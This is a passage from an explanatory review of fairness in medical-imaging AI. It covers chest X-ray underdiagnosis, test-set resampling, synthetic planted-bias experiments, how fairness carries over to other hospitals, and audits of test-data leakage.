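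Their second point is that if doctors underdiagnosed a group, a random split puts those mistakes into the test set too, so a model scores better by copying them, as in the earlier example of the hospital that misses mild disease in women. Reading a gap as underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are right in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be right too, and the model could not have learned to underdiagnose from them.

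That contradiction is a real problem for the claim that models absorb and amplify doctors' underdiagnosis but, as Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the models are fair. A model can underdiagnose a group even when every label is correct, for instance because it was trained on too few patients from that group. Their fair model also does not match what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured. A model that finds disease the doctors missed would appear to overdiagnose the underserved groups, but the measured overdiagnosis in those groups was lower. Differences in age and prevalence fit the results better than a fair model penalised by bad labels.

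Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had conceded in the original paper that their labels come from clinical records and may contain the bias in question. They had argued for equal underdiagnosis rates even where prevalence differs, because a patient sent home with an untreated disease is worse off whatever the statistical reason. They had also argued against giving each group its own threshold, because groups such as young Black women on Medicaid are too small for a reliable one. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a second objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both objections that year.

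*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* still uses this measure. It reports that the false positive rate for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR differs by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Bernhardt and colleagues' first point matters most for groups like these.

### Resampling the test set

If the gaps come from who is in the test set, changing the test set should shrink them even when the model stays the same. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

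1. Train a disease model as usual and score it on the original test set, with one threshold that gives a false positive rate of 20% over all patients.
2. Decide what the test population should look like. They wanted equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients, with the same ages and the same prevalence of disease in each group.
3. Draw images at random from the original test set until it matches, putting each image back after drawing it. Some images then appear several times and others not at all.
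4. Compute each group's error rates again and compare them with the originals.

Resampling a test set to balance age can remove a racial gap in error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model wrongly clears 30% of sick patients under 50 and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. If 20% of the sick White patients are under 50, the model misses 14% of them. If half of the sick Black patients are under 50, it misses 20%. When both groups are resampled so that 35% are under 50, the model misses 17% of each, because the gap came entirely from the difference in age between the groups.

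The rates Glocker and colleagues measured, in percent, were these. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Dataset, task and measure | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding", false positive rate | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding", false positive rate | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion, sensitivity | 77 | 71 | 78 | 72 |
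| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion, sensitivity | 84 | 79 | 85 | 80 |

Resampling the test sets removed the gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients on CheXpert and cut it from six points to one on MIMIC-CXR. The gap in detecting pleural effusion did not change. On MIMIC-CXR, this second gap seems to come from the decision threshold, because Black patients also had fewer false positives and their AUROC was no lower. On CheXpert, the AUROC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients, and Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models really are worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients.

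Balancing prevalence cannot have closed the "no finding" gap by itself. The false positive rate is calculated only from patients with a disease label, so adding or removing healthy patients does not change it. The choice of sick patients to represent each group must have mattered, and their age is the obvious candidate. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were two to five years younger on average, and Glocker and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of younger patients' images clustered towards "no finding".

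They also swapped the training sets, testing the MIMIC-CXR model on CheXpert and vice versa. For "no finding", the false positive rates of Black and White patients were the same as before the swap, to the percentage point, which suggests that the test set, not the training set, produced the gap. This evidence is only suggestive, because in both datasets Black patients are younger and more often labelled "no finding", so a model could learn the same pattern from either.

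Glocker and colleagues also tested whether the models use race. They froze the CheXpert disease model and trained a new output layer to predict race from its internal features. This layer identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave the same result. Being able to predict race from a model's features is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to detect it.

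Resampling the test set balanced race, age and prevalence but not sex, and on CheXpert it introduced a gap in sensitivity between women and men. Sensitivity for "no finding" was 79% for both before resampling, and 78% for women and 82% for men after. Resampling also makes results look more certain than they are, because drawing the same images again narrows the confidence intervals without adding patients. The original CheXpert test set has only 312 "no finding" images of Black patients, and the confidence interval for sensitivity on them narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82% after resampling.

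### What resampling cannot correct

Resampling changes how often each patient counts but not their labels. If doctors recorded some sick Black patients as healthy, a model that correctly detects their disease is still scored as wrong on a resampled test set. Bernhardt and colleagues and Glocker and colleagues agree that the remedy is to label the images again, which is slow and expensive. Relabelling is needed because software-generated labels can be inaccurate. On part of CheXpert, the labelling software's "no finding" label had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as low as 0.76 out of 1 when compared with radiologists' readings.

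Researchers also cannot balance groups on characteristics that were never recorded. How advanced the disease was and why the doctor ordered the X-ray may both differ between groups, and neither is among the characteristics that Glocker and colleagues balanced. Sometimes the group label itself is missing. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients who went to intensive care, which leaves about 100,000 X-rays without them. Any resampling by race therefore starts from the sicker patients.

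In the invented example, the gap disappears after resampling, but the model still misses 20% of the sick Black patients who actually come to the hospital and 14% of the White ones. Resampling shows that the remedy should address age. It does not change what happens to the patients, which was Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' original concern.

### Synthetic brains with a planted shortcut

When researchers inject bias into real images, any bias already there remains. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) avoided this by generating all their images. They deformed a template of an average brain to make 2,002 three-dimensional scans of different simulated people. To represent the disease, they further deformed one small region, the left insular cortex, in about half of the scans.

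The planted bias was a third deformation (the "mark") in a different region. Its only connection to the disease was that 70% of the sick brains had it, compared with 30% of the healthy ones. Stanley and colleagues made three versions of the same 2,002 people: one without the mark, one with it next to the disease region, and one with it in the opposite hemisphere. Since everything else was identical, including the networks' starting weights, any change in the results had to come from the mark.

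They compared ordinary training with three remedies. Reweighing gives some training images more weight than others so that disease is equally common with and without the mark. By the standard formula, a sick brain with the mark gets a weight of 0.71 and a healthy brain with the mark gets 1.67. Unlearning adjusts the network until a classifier can no longer detect the mark from the network's features. The last remedy trains a separate model for each group. The table below shows the results in percent when the mark is next to the disease region. Each cell gives the result for brains with the mark first, then for brains without it.

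| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2 / 87.2 | 93.9 / 73.5 | 26.8 / 7.8 |
| Reweighing | 84.7 / 84.0 | 84.3 / 84.7 | 14.4 / 16.3 |
| Unlearning | 87.3 / 86.0 | 92.7 / 81.5 | 26.8 / 12.4 |
| Separate models | 88.1 / 87.4 | 92.7 / 72.1 | 24.1 / 6.9 |

The test set carried the same mark in the same proportions as the training set, the case that Jones and colleagues left out. Ordinary training used the mark as a shortcut, which raised overall accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 84.8% for the same people without the mark. Reweighing removed the shortcut and had the lowest accuracy in both groups. It would therefore rank last on a leaderboard of worst-group accuracy, although it was the only method that detected the disease equally well in both groups.

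The ranking reverses, even without retraining, if the mark stops predicting the disease. If half the patients in each group were sick and the error rates stayed the same, ordinary training would be 83.5% accurate for brains with the mark and 82.9% for those without. Reweighing would be 85.0% and 84.2% accurate.

Unlearning left a sensitivity gap of about 11 points even though the mark could no longer be detected in the network's features. Stanley and colleagues suspect that the mark and the disease were too similar to separate, since unlearning worked better when they were in opposite hemispheres. Unlearning also cut accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3% when applied to the brains without any mark.

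Whether separate models count as a successful remedy depends on the comparison. Stanley and colleagues correctly report that the mark added almost nothing to the models' gap, but that gap was already more than 20 points on the unmarked brains. One model was trained mostly on sick brains and the other mostly on healthy ones, so each learned to favour the more common diagnosis in its training data. With real patients, a researcher could not have known that the remedy itself was producing the gap.

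Reweighing's clear win is also partly due to the experimental design. The only flaw in these data is that disease is more common in one group, which is exactly what reweighing corrects. It would not have this advantage if the labels were wrong.

### Balanced and random test sets

Glocker and colleagues balanced a test set to find out where a gap came from. Other researchers have balanced theirs routinely, which can make the methods under test look better than they are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed this in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, while comparing ways to make fair predictions from tables of personal data. Established machine-learning methods were fairer and more accurate than methods that prompt a large language model with a few worked examples. Earlier papers had reported good results for the prompting methods, but they had used test sets with equal numbers from each group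 and each outcome.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues used eight prompting methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to predict from US census records whether a person earns over $50,000. They tested each method three times on 512 balanced cases and three times on 512 cases drawn at random. The averages over the eight methods were as follows, where 0 means no gap.

| Gap between groups | Sex, balanced | Sex, random | Race, balanced | Race, random |
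|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| Sensitivity | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.162 |

Li and colleagues report that moving to random test sets raises the first gap by 138% and the second by 50%. They conclude that balanced test sets overstate fairness, but the two increases need different explanations.

Much of the difference between the gaps measured on balanced and random test sets is arithmetic. In the census records that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women were high earners. Consider a model with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 15% for both sexes. On a test set where half of each sex are high earners, it would predict a high income for 42.5% of both men and women. On a random test set, it would do so for 32.1% of men and 21.2% of women, a gap of nearly 11 points. The model satisfies equalised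 odds on both test sets.

A gap in sensitivity should not depend on the mix in this way, because it is measured only among actual high earners. The gap hardly changed for sex but doubled for race, which accounts for the whole rise. Part of that may be chance, because a balanced set of 512 contains 128 high earners from each racial group, while a random one contains far fewer from the smaller group and so gives a noisier estimate. The measure also ignores the direction of a difference, so when there is no real gap, noise can only push it above zero.

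The ranking of the methods also depended on the test set. On the balanced set for sex, the most accurate of the eight methods was a prompt whose examples were also balanced by group and income, at 75.7%. On the random set, it ranked second-last, at 74.9%. The method that ranked first on the random set, at 84.2%, was second-last on the balanced set, at 70.7%. It rarely predicts a high income, which increases accuracy when most people do not have one.

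Li and colleagues advise testing mainly on realistic data, which is sound advice for someone about to deploy a model. A balanced test set is useful for a different purpose, checking whether the model treats comparable people alike. When a paper reports only balanced results, readers may mistake them for performance on realistic data. Reporting both makes that mistake less likely.

### From injected bias to real bias

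Injecting a known bias lets researchers identify the cause of a performance gap. Stanley and colleagues can say that the mark produced the gap because they have the same brains without it. Researchers studying real patients cannot make that comparison. Experiments with injected bias can also refute general claims. One data set like theirs is enough to show that making a group undetectable does not guarantee equal error rates, or that the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a random split can be the one relying on a shortcut.

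These experiments are much weaker evidence about which method to use. Jones and colleagues mislabelled sick patients at random, whereas doctors presumably miss mild and unusual cases more often than obvious ones. A model could average out random errors but still learn systematic ones. Each of their biased copies also had a single injected fault, while real collections may combine differences in age, prevalence and labelling, as Bernhardt and colleagues think the chest X-ray datasets do. Results have already failed to carry over from one artificial test to another. Jones and colleagues point out that methods for removing group information, including EnD, succeeded on handwritten digits with planted colours, but that such methods failed on a more complex set of altered photographs.

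Stanley and colleagues do not expect their numbers to hold for real data, and they propose testing methods on synthetic images first, before anyone draws conclusions from patient data. This seems right, because a method that cannot remove one known bias from simulated brain images is not ready to be tested on data with several unknown ones.

Jones and colleagues explain that a proper test needs biased training data and an unbiased test set from the real world. Such a test is difficult because researchers seldom know all the biases in their data, and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it. Researchers usually test on images from a second hospital instead. The difference between training and test data is then real, but researchers did not introduce it themselves, so they don't know exactly what it consists of.

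## Fairness measured at other hospitals

Hospitals often use diagnostic models that someone else trained on another hospital's patients. A fairness method is of little use to them if it narrows gaps between patient groups only at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how much of the benefit remains at other hospitals. They trained thousands of models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, then measured the gaps both there and on collections from elsewhere.

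### Six X-ray collections and 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues used 357,167 images from MIMIC-CXR as their home data and kept 15% of them for testing. The other five collections differ from MIMIC-CXR in many ways at once.

| Collection | Place | Images | Labelled "no finding" | Pneumothorax | Patients over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% | 16.0% |
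| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | 28.4% | 0.9% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% | 22.6% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The models had four separate tasks: "no finding", pleural effusion, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race, and sex combined with race.

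Yang and colleagues compared six training algorithms: ERM, resampling, GroupDRO, an adversarial method called DANN, its class-conditional version CDANN, and MA, which ignores groups and averages the network's weights over the course of training. With 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds for each combination, they trained 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models.

For each task, they measured the rate of the error that would harm a patient more. For "no finding" this was the false positive rate, as in the underdiagnosis dispute, and for the three diseases it was the share of cases the model missed. The fairness gap was the difference in this rate between two groups, such as patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40.

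They also trained models on 32,259 skin images from the ISIC collection and 6,800 retinal photographs from the ODIR collection, but tested each model only on images from the collection it was trained on. The gaps on skin images were under 2 percentage points. On the retinal photographs, the share of missed retinopathy cases differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, but by only 3 points between the sexes.

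### Demographic shortcuts and the gap at home

A demographic shortcut is a link between group and disease that holds in the training data but has no clinical basis. Yang and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's age group, sex or race from a model's frozen features, to see how far the model could be using such a shortcut. Glocker and colleagues had earlier done much the same for race.

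Models with more demographic information in their features had larger fairness gaps, with correlations ranging from 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex to 0.82 for "no finding" and age. As Yang and colleagues note, these correlations do not show that the models use the information.

With ERM, gaps between age groups reached 30 points. For cardiomegaly, the miss rates of the oldest and youngest adults differed by 20 points, and some GroupDRO and DANN models closed that gap with a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues call a model "locally optimal" if, on home data, no other model with at least the same AUROC has a smaller gap. Several models usually qualify, because one may have a slightly higher AUROC and another a slightly smaller gap.

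The gains came with drawbacks that AUROC did not show. A model is calibrated for a group if, among the patients in that group to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% are ill. For "no finding", models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex combined with race. Fairer models also had lower F1 scores.

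### How the gap changed elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then compared each model's results in Boston with its results on the outside collections, which they merged, a step that can itself alter a fairness gap. Models with higher overall AUROC in Boston also had higher overall AUROC elsewhere.

A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness at other hospitals. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked almost perfectly. For pneumothorax and sex combined with race, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was below 0.5 in half of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and negative in five of them.

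The model with the smallest fairness gap at the hospital where it was trained can have a larger gap than other models elsewhere, as an invented example shows. Suppose Hospital 1 X-rays most women on an old machine, and its blurred images lower the model's disease scores. A model trained with ERM misses 10% of sick men and 16% of sick women. A model trained with a fairness method learns to raise the score of any X-ray that looks like a woman's, and it misses 10% of sick patients of each sex. Hospital 2 uses the same new machine for everyone. There, the ERM model misses 10% of sick patients of each sex, while the corrected model still raises women's scores and misses 6% of sick women and 10% of sick men. It also gives more healthy women a false alarm. Choosing the model with the smaller gap at Hospital 1 (0 points rather than 6) would therefore produce a gap of 4 points at Hospital 2 instead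 of none.

Yang and colleagues separate the home gap from what the move adds:

gap elsewhere = gap at home + (rise in group 1's error) − (rise in group 2's error)

Fairness methods that use only home data act on the first term, the gap at home. Yang and colleagues trained an ERM model for "no finding" on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the false positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 points, so such methods would have had almost nothing to correct. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The equation only breaks down the gap and does not explain why the move affected women more.

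### When several things shift at once

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions that guarantee a gap stays the same. X denotes the model's input, A the group and Y the true condition.

- The gap in the share of patients flagged stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution at both sites, so that P(X | A) is unchanged.
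- The equalised-odds gap stays the same if this holds separately for the sick and the healthy in each group, so that P(X | A, Y) is unchanged.

If the second hospital differs only in seeing more women, both guarantees hold. If the disease is also more common among those women, only the second guarantee holds. If the hospital also uses a different scanner, neither holds. Schrouff and colleagues call a change in several of these factors at once a compound shift, and they found one in both medical applications they studied.

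One model identified skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states, and a prediction counted as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. On 1,924 other US cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference between age groups was 12.86 points.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of which variables influence which. They then tested each variable, reweighting the data so that the variables influencing it matched across the two countries. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three skin conditions differed in frequency even after the researchers allowed for age and sex. The images also differed between the countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex, perhaps partly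 because the number of photographs per case differed. Because of these differences, neither guarantee applied.

The second application used a single hospital, the Boston one that supplied the MIMIC-CXR data. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on records from its general intensive-care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then tested it on the cardiac units. Accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

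They then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The correction was fitted to the pattern of errors in the general units, so in the cardiac units it probably helped patients who did not need it, much as the corrected model did in the scanner example.

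### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to pick a model without data from the places that will use it. Yang and colleagues call a model "globally optimal" if it keeps both its performance and its fairness in new places, and they looked for measurements on the developer's own data that would identify such models.

They first discarded every model whose AUROC on the home validation set was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. From the rest, they picked one model by each of eight criteria, such as the smallest home gap, the best overall performance or the least demographic information in the features. They compared each pick with an "oracle" choice, the model with the smallest gap on the outside data. A criterion's score was how much larger its model's outside gap was than the oracle's, averaged over 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute.

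The two criteria that picked the model with the least demographic information did better than picking the model with the smallest fairness gap at the home hospital. Yang and colleagues also compared algorithms by taking the model with the smallest home gap from each, and the DANN models came closest to the oracle. In the scanner example, the corrected model failed because it could recognise a woman's X-ray. A model without that ability could not have learned the same correction.

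The reported p-values overstate the evidence for this ranking. Yang and colleagues report p ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴ for the comparison of one of the two information criteria with the smallest home gap, and p ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ERM. The test they name compares the ranks of two sets of values. With 42 values in each set, its p-value cannot fall below 10⁻²⁵, so they presumably applied it to their 1,000 bootstrap resamples as if each were a new observation. A p-value calculated this way would shrink as more resamples were drawn, although the number of patients stayed the same.

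The 42 combinations are also less varied than they sound. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so all the evidence on race comes from Stanford. The NIH and SIIM collections both come from Bethesda and have almost the same age profile, so they are hardly independent tests. VinDr contains only about 44 images with pneumothorax. If these are spread evenly over the ages, the miss rate for patients over 80 is calculated from about two images.

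### The apparent clash with the futility proof

Jones and colleagues found no benefit from removing group information when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, but Yang and colleagues recommend removing it. Comparing their measurements resolves much of the disagreement.

| | Jones and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they score | Accuracy within each group | Difference between two groups' error rates |
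| Same-distribution test | Random splits of unaltered data | Random split of MIMIC-CXR |
| Result there | Accuracy lower or about the same | Smaller gaps, similar AUROC, worse calibration |
| Shifted test | Training data with one planted bias, unaltered test data | Outside collections with unknown differences |
| Result there | Gains mainly for blurred images, where images reveal the group clearly | Models with less group information have smaller gaps on average |

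On same-distribution data, both results can be true of the same model. In the earlier example of two groups and one sign of disease, switching to the blind rule lowers accuracy by five points but closes an 80-point gap in sensitivity. Jones and colleagues would record the drop in accuracy as a loss, while Yang and colleagues would record the closed gap as a gain.

On shifted data, the two studies mostly test different things. Jones and colleagues saw gains only where the group is easy to identify from the images, as age, race and sex are in chest X-rays. Jones and Glocker describe an experiment in which researchers relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy before training. On clean test data, accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where a classifier could predict the group with an AUROC above 0.9. In the other datasets, the model could not easily tell the groups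 apart, so the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels.

A chest X-ray model can learn a hospital's habits towards one group, and removing group information is most likely to help such a model. Yang and colleagues used only chest X-rays in their outside tests, so their results provide little evidence about images that reveal the group less clearly, such as retinal photographs.

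DANN is designed to make a model's features fully independent of the group. Parikh and colleagues show that, when a disease is more common in one group, a model with such features cannot satisfy equalised odds unless its predictions are useless. On US census data, enforcing full independence raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40, whereas enforcing it only within each class lowered the gap to 0.08. Disease prevalence also differs between most groups in MIMIC-CXR, so a DANN that made features fully independent of the group should have left a gap in error rates there.

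The likely explanation is that the demographic information was only partly removed, as Parikh and colleagues suspect happened in earlier successes. Yang and colleagues compared models with more and less demographic information, but did not test models with none. Their result supports reducing the information, but it gives no reason to expect that removing all of it would be better still, and it does not establish how much a developer should remove.

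The second disagreement is about who benefits, because a smaller gap at an outside hospital may result from levelling down. Yang and colleagues guarded against useless models with their 5% rule and report that the models that passed also performed satisfactorily elsewhere. But the rule is generous, since the worst-group AUROCs of ERM, EnD, SWAD and SAM in Zong and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR results all lie within four points of each other. To answer Jones and colleagues' question, researchers would have to compare each group's error rates at the outside hospitals under DANN and ERM.

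### Newer evidence

A correlation between demographic information and unfairness could arise because some training settings produce both. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested the link directly by altering features from large pretrained image models so that no linear classifier could recover sex, race or age from the data used for the fit. They then trained disease classifiers on the original and the altered features. On 3,000 held-out CheXpert patients, the alteration reduced the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups.

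This supports the first half of the argument by Yang and colleagues, that group information contributes to the gap on data from the same source as the training data. It does not test the second half, because the test patients came from the same collection as the training patients. Askari and Golnari also fitted the alteration on all patients, including the test set. They present it as a way to study the model, not as a remedy for clinics.

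Results from several sites match Yang and colleagues' finding about which gaps are largest. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) evaluates six models, trained on paired images and text, on MIMIC-CXR, the NIH collection and NEATX. It reports gaps between age groups but more even results for sex and race.

Adding synthetic training data may also help fairness carry over to other hospitals. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) added synthetic images of under-represented groups and conditions to the training data and reported fairer results on shifted data. Their approach does not depend on hiding the group from the model.

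Researchers do not always test new methods on data from other hospitals. *SWiFT* (2025), which fine-tunes selected weights of a trained network, trains on MIMIC-CXR and tests on CheXpert and the NIH collection. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* uses only the NIH collection because of limited computing power, and leaves other hospitals to future work.

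### What an outside test set cannot settle

A model can show a larger fairness gap on another hospital's data without having become less fair, because that data is a different sample with its own biases. Wrong labels alone can produce a larger gap. Suppose a model for "no finding" wrongly clears 10% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, regardless of sex. In the other hospital's data, 4% of the women labelled as ill are healthy, while the men's labels are all correct. The measured false positive rate is 10% for men and 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 90% = 13.2% for women. This 3.2-point gap is as large as the one Yang and colleagues found when they moved a model from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR.

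Case mix can have the same effect. All six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* did worse on pneumothorax when the image showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. At a hospital where a larger share of men than women already had a drain when they were X-rayed, such a model would miss pneumothorax more often in women, even if it did not use the patient's sex.

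A fairness gap can also open at a new hospital because the decision threshold no longer suits the patients there. Two groups can have nearly equal error rates at one threshold but unequal rates at another. Yang and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 score, which depends on how common the label is, and "no finding" applies to 10.0% of CheXpert images but 39.8% of those in MIMIC-CXR.

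The tests of Schrouff and colleagues can narrow down the causes, but only among variables that both sites recorded. In the intensive-care data, the reason for admission probably caused most of the differences, but the researchers did not have it. The tests can also miss shifts when samples are small, so finding no shift does not show that there was none. Relabelling a sample from both hospitals by the same standard would at least separate differences in labelling from differences in patients.

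Even a good result on an outside dataset comes from patients whom doctors have already treated. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* distinguishes such retrospective tests from prospective ones, which follow a model in use, because patient populations change over the years and clinicians may not trust or adopt the model. Schrouff and colleagues advise developers to collect some data early from sites where they expect to deploy a model, while they can still change the model.

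## Audits that found test data in training and tuning

A test score estimates how a model will do on new patients only if no information about the test patients influenced the model beforehand. Such influence is called data leakage, and it can occur even with a test set from another hospital if researchers tune their models on it. Auditors have found leakage in the code of a widely used fairness benchmark, in the official code of a fairness method for eye scans and in two popular collections of skin images. They have rarely measured how much the leakage changed the results. In the clearest case, a fairness method that had ranked above ordinary fine-tuning ranked below it when auditors selected models without using test data, but the change in selection may not have been the only cause.

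### Four routes of leakage

**Preprocessing before the split.** Researchers usually prepare data before training, for example by rescaling numbers, filling in missing values or dropping uninformative features. Many of these steps use statistics such as the mean age. If researchers compute these on the whole dataset before splitting it, the training data carry a little information about the test patients. With thousands of patients this hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if the preparation uses the labels. For example, if a researcher has 10,000 measurements of 100 patients, none of them related to the disease, and keeps the 20 that best match the labels of all 100 patients, these will match the test patients' labels partly by luck. A model that uses them will look accurate on the test set even though it has learned nothing about the disease. Askari and Golnari leaked test data this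 way when they fitted their alteration of image features on all patients.

**The same patient in the training and test sets.** A large network can memorise individual training images. If the test set contains another picture of a mole it was trained on, the network can recognise the mole and repeat the memorised diagnosis. This favours methods that memorise more. In an invented example, 40% of the test images show lesions that also appear in the training set. A model trained with ERM correctly classifies 95% of these images and 75% of those showing new lesions. A fairness method that restricts the network more scores 85% and 77%. Overall, ERM scores 83% and the fairness method 80%, although the fairness method is better on new lesions.

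Repeated patients can also create a gap between groups' scores. If 40% of one group's test images are repeats but only 10% of the other's, the ERM model scores 83% for the first group and 77% for the second, even though it performs equally well on new lesions from both.

**Tuning on test scores.** Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, the weight of a fairness penalty and when to stop training. If they keep whichever settings give the highest test score, chance tends to inflate the score they report, even though no test image enters training.

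**Pretraining on test images.** Many teams now start from an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn an image into a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on top. Encoder developers often train on the same public collections that other researchers use for testing. The encoder may then represent the test images better than it represents images from a new hospital, even if its developers never used the labels.

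### The FairPrep audit of 2019

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019), Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues compared fairness methods on tables of personal data, and other researchers could reuse their code. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, inspected that code and IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, then built a framework of their own to prevent the faults they found. (A 2025 framework also called FairPrep is a different work.)

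The most serious fault was in tuning. For each fairness method, the benchmark code evaluated every candidate setting on the test set and returned the best one. The baseline models, to which some fairness methods add a correction, ran only with default settings. A fairness method's result could therefore be the best of many on the test set, while the baseline had only one.

The code also handled missing values before splitting the data, which Schelter and colleagues list as a second breach of isolation. This probably leaked nothing, because the default routine deleted incomplete records, and the decision to delete a record depends on that record alone. Adding a routine that fills in missing values from the rest of the data would have caused leakage. Both codebases also transformed features before splitting, but Schelter and colleagues found no transformation that used statistics from the test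 data.

Deleting incomplete records causes a different problem by leaving some people out of the results. In a standard set of US census records, 2,399 of 32,561 people have missing values, and the country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

FairPrep learns every preprocessing step from the training data and has users choose a model by its validation scores. Schelter and colleagues used it in three experiments, each with 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

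- **Tuning.** They predicted the credit risk of 1,000 people, using logistic regression and decision trees combined with several fairness methods, in 1,344 runs. In many cases, tuning the underlying model increased accuracy and made the fairness scores vary less from one random split to another.
- **Scaling.** They predicted promotions for 118 firefighters in 216 runs. Without rescaling the numbers, logistic regression was often less than 50% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Decision trees did equally well with and without rescaling.
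- **Missing values.** They predicted income from the census records in 530 runs, with incomplete records either deleted or filled in. Models were more accurate on the filled-in records than on complete ones. Schelter and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of high earners among people with incomplete records (14%, compared with 24%), since low earners are easier to classify. Including these people did not noticeably change how evenly the models predicted high incomes across racial groups.

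Friedler and colleagues reported that fairness results varied widely between random splits. Schelter and colleagues suggest that untuned baselines caused this variation, although they could not reproduce the original results directly, partly because the original code did not fix its random seeds. Small test sets are another likely cause, since a 20% test split of the credit data contains only 200 people.

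None of the three experiments compares selection on the test set with selection on a validation set. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the benchmark's ranking but does not show that a clean protocol would have changed it.

### How much selection on the test set adds

The size of the effect follows from basic statistics. If a model's true accuracy in a group is p and the test set has n patients from that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

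√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 200, this is 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a fairness method, all with a true accuracy of 85% in the worst group, and that their measurement errors are independent. The 20 test scores will be spread around 85%. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about

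85 + 1.87 × 2.52 ≈ 89.7%

The researcher reports 89.7%, but the chosen setting will be right for only 85% of new patients, like the other 19.

A baseline with the same true accuracy that ran once scores 85% on average, so the fairness method appears to add 4.7 points to worst-group accuracy when it adds nothing. The baseline and the 20 settings are equally good and equally likely to come first, so the baseline wins only about once in 21 comparisons. Even a fairness method with a true accuracy of 82% would be expected to reach about 87% with its best setting and outrank the baseline. If the baseline also had 20 attempts, both scores would be too high, but equally good methods would each win about half the time.

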